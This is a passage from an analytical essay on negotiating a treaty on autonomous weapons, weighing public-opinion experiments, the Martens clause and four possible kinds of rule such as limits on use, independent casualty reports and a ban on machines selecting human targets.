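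Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but the treaty might bind only countries that already agree with its rules. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions.

### Would breaking a rule cost a government anything?

A sceptic could use the experiments to argue that no treaty limiting autonomous weapons would restrain a great power. If a government signed such a treaty and then broke it, its own voters would excuse it, and Schwartz's results suggest that its allies' publics would excuse it about as readily. Rival publics would condemn it, but they already disapproved of it. The government would therefore lose little support, and it could still use the treaty to accuse its rivals.

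Nobody has tested this whole chain of reasoning, and part of it doesn't follow. A government is deterred by the approval it would lose if it broke the rule. Voters who favour their own country approve of its actions more to begin with, but that approval can still fall as much as a rival's would, or more. Schwartz's last experiment illustrates this with about 900 Americans, who read about a strike on the Islamic State laboratory by the United States or Russia, using either conventional or nuclear weapons. The Russian figures are calculated from the gaps he reports.

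| Country | Approve, conventional | Approve, nuclear | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.8% | 62.9% | −10 points |
| Russia | about 49% | about 47% | −2 points |

Americans judged Russia much more harshly than the United States, whichever weapon was used. But using nuclear weapons lowered their approval of the United States by about 10 points and of Russia by only about 2. The 95% interval for this difference is about 12.5 points either way, so it could be due to chance. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that Americans enforced the norm against nuclear weapons only when a rival broke it.

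Other experiments found that people object to civilian deaths caused by their own government and to torture by its allies. The clearest exception is that Americans did not require UN approval for American strikes. An American government might therefore lose little public support at home if it broke a rule that required outside approval.

Bias has more scope when people decide whether a violation happened at all. Silverman found that Pakistanis' beliefs about a strike depended more on who had carried it out than on the reported casualties. The loss of approval after a reported violation is roughly

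share who believe the report × fall in approval among those who believe it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a country's approval falls by 15 points among people who believe it broke a rule, whether it is their own country or a rival. If 80% of people believe a report about a rival, the rival's overall approval falls by 12 points. If only 40% believe the same report about their own country, its approval falls by 6. Their own country loses half as much approval for the same act, even though they apply the same moral standard to both.

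Losing approval abroad also matters more to a government that needs foreign help. Lupu and Wallace's experiments suggest that a rebel group or a small state could lose economic aid by breaking the law. The United States, Russia and China depend less on such aid, so foreign opinion probably restrains them less. This is an inference, because the experiments measured what respondents wanted, not how combatants behaved.

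People in several countries share some reactions that a rule could draw on, notably to civilian deaths, the risk of error and outside approval. This makes it plausible that people in rival countries would accept the same rule as reasonable. It doesn't show that Russians or Chinese would punish their own governments for breaking the rule, or that they could.

### What the Martens clause can support

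The CCW's preamble repeats the Martens clause, with its appeal to "the dictates of public conscience". So when Russia says existing law is enough, it is relying on a body of law that includes the clause.

Under the narrow reading of the Martens Clause, opinion surveys have no direct legal effect, and even the broader reading has limits. In 1996 the International Court of Justice affirmed that the clause applied to nuclear weapons but could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Since the clause did not settle that question, an opinion poll is unlikely to make autonomous weapons illegal under it.

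Framing effects weaken the case further. Most respondents opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, which did not compare them with any alternative. But most participants in the American drone experiment chose the autonomous drone when told that the remote one was more likely to hit civilians. A court that wanted to consult public conscience would have to decide which facts to give people before asking for their views.

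Someone who accepts an autonomous weapon because it spares civilians is still following her conscience. But existing law already requires armies to spare civilians, so her principle adds no separate reason to ban these weapons. The public conscience would be a reason to oppose autonomous weapons as such only to the extent that people reject them even when they are safer.

Some opinions seem to depend less on framing. Most Americans in the University of Maryland survey wanted a treaty even after judging arguments on both sides, and people in all nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues studied wanted human control over life-and-death decisions. Lawyers could reasonably use this evidence to interpret existing duties. For instance, they might read a duty to take precautions as requiring that whoever activates a weapon can foresee what it will attack and can stop it. Governments could also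 treat the evidence as a reason to negotiate. Both uses are inferences from surveys, not settled law, and the surveys include hardly anyone from the countries where drones have killed the most people.

### Four kinds of rule

The experiments measured reactions to particular strikes and weapons. They did not test how people in rival countries would judge the four kinds of rule below, so we can only infer how well each would work.

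#### Limits that apply to every user

A treaty could restrict how armies use autonomous weapons, whoever owns them. It might limit how large an area a weapon searches for targets or how long it stays active, or forbid its use where civilians are present. The experiments support this approach best, because people in several countries react to error and civilian deaths, and because Lupu and Wallace's respondents held governments and rebels to the same standard.

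The September report already requires control and human judgement, but Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. If each government decides what counts as adequate control, citizens will probably trust their own government's decision and doubt a rival's. A specific limit, such as thirty minutes of unsupervised operation, would leave less room for this bias than a requirement of "appropriate" control. No experiment has compared public reactions to precise and vague rules, so this advantage is an inference from how people fill gaps in a story with what they already believe about a country.

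Precise limits could also be harder to agree on. People on the left and right accept different numbers of civilian deaths, and governments would probably disagree about an acceptable error rate. A limit on time or area doesn't require governments to state how many deaths are acceptable.

#### Independent casualty reports

People can't apply a common standard if they disagree about what happened. An independent body could investigate strikes by every party to a conflict, using the same methods, and publish the number of civilians killed. For autonomous weapons, it could also examine the weapon's records to find out whether a person or a machine selected the target.

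In the invented example above, if 70% of people believed a report regardless of which country it blamed, each government would lose 10.5 points. The rival would lose less than before, and the respondents' own country would lose more. It is uncertain whether any organisation could earn that much trust. Criticism from the UN or Human Rights Watch lowered American approval of drone strikes, so outside sources have some influence. But Silverman's respondents formed their beliefs partly out of loyalty, and people might dismiss a report that accused their own side.

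Reports could be more convincing if investigators from rival countries signed them together, because people may give more weight to critics who seem to argue against their own side's interests. Trump's primary voters may have responded to military leaders in this way. A researcher could test whether joint reports are more convincing by attributing the same casualty figures to a government, a human rights group or a joint team, and varying which country carried out the strike.

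Such a body would need access to places and records that armies usually keep secret. The United States has proposed only voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. These exchanges might build confidence, but a government could leave out its worst cases.

#### Outside approval or review

Approval by allies or the UN made strikes seem more legitimate in most of the experiments, so a treaty might require such approval. But an American government would face little pressure at home to seek it, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any decision against itself. Approval by allies alone would probably not satisfy rivals. If people treat friendly countries almost like their own, as Schwartz found, a rival public may see the allies as accomplices rather than independent judges.

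It would also be impractical for outsiders to approve each strike when an army attacks more than 1,000 targets in a day. They could more easily review a weapon before an army uses it, and again after any major change to its software. At the September meeting, France and the United States both said the legal review of modified weapons needed more work. A treaty could let experts from several blocs inspect the test results without seeing the code.

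The survey evidence for this kind of review is weak because respondents judged the approval of strikes, not of weapons. Some valued approval because they thought it made a strike lawful, and a technical inspection of the weapon might not reassure them that it did. In the American drone experiment, a brief promise that officers would be accountable did not persuade people that anyone would answer for mistakes, which is another reason for caution.

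#### A ban on machines selecting human targets

A treaty could forbid autonomous weapons that select people as targets but allow those that shoot down missiles or destroy radars. The same rule would apply to every country, and nobody would need to count casualties to know whether a state had broken it. The rule would also fit the widespread view that a human should control decisions about life and death.

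The working definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target", whether the target is a person or an object. The opinion surveys also did not distinguish between these cases. Some respondents who accepted an AI-controlled defence system may have imagined it hitting missiles, and might have rejected it if the targets were people.

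Support for a ban could also weaken as the technology improves, because many respondents in the American drone experiment preferred a human pilot only if this did not make civilians less safe. If autonomous weapons became clearly more accurate, these respondents would have to accept additional civilian deaths to support a ban that kept a human in control.

Fear of cheating is a more immediate problem. The same drone can be operated remotely or autonomously, so someone who sees it attack may be unable to tell which mode it was in. In the 2025 Gallup poll, more Americans supported developing autonomous weapons when the question raised the possibility that other countries would develop them first. Even a false rumour that a rival had secretly broken the ban could have a similar effect. Inspectors would therefore need access to the weapons' software and records, and the treaty would need a way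 to resolve accusations before governments used them as a reason to leave.
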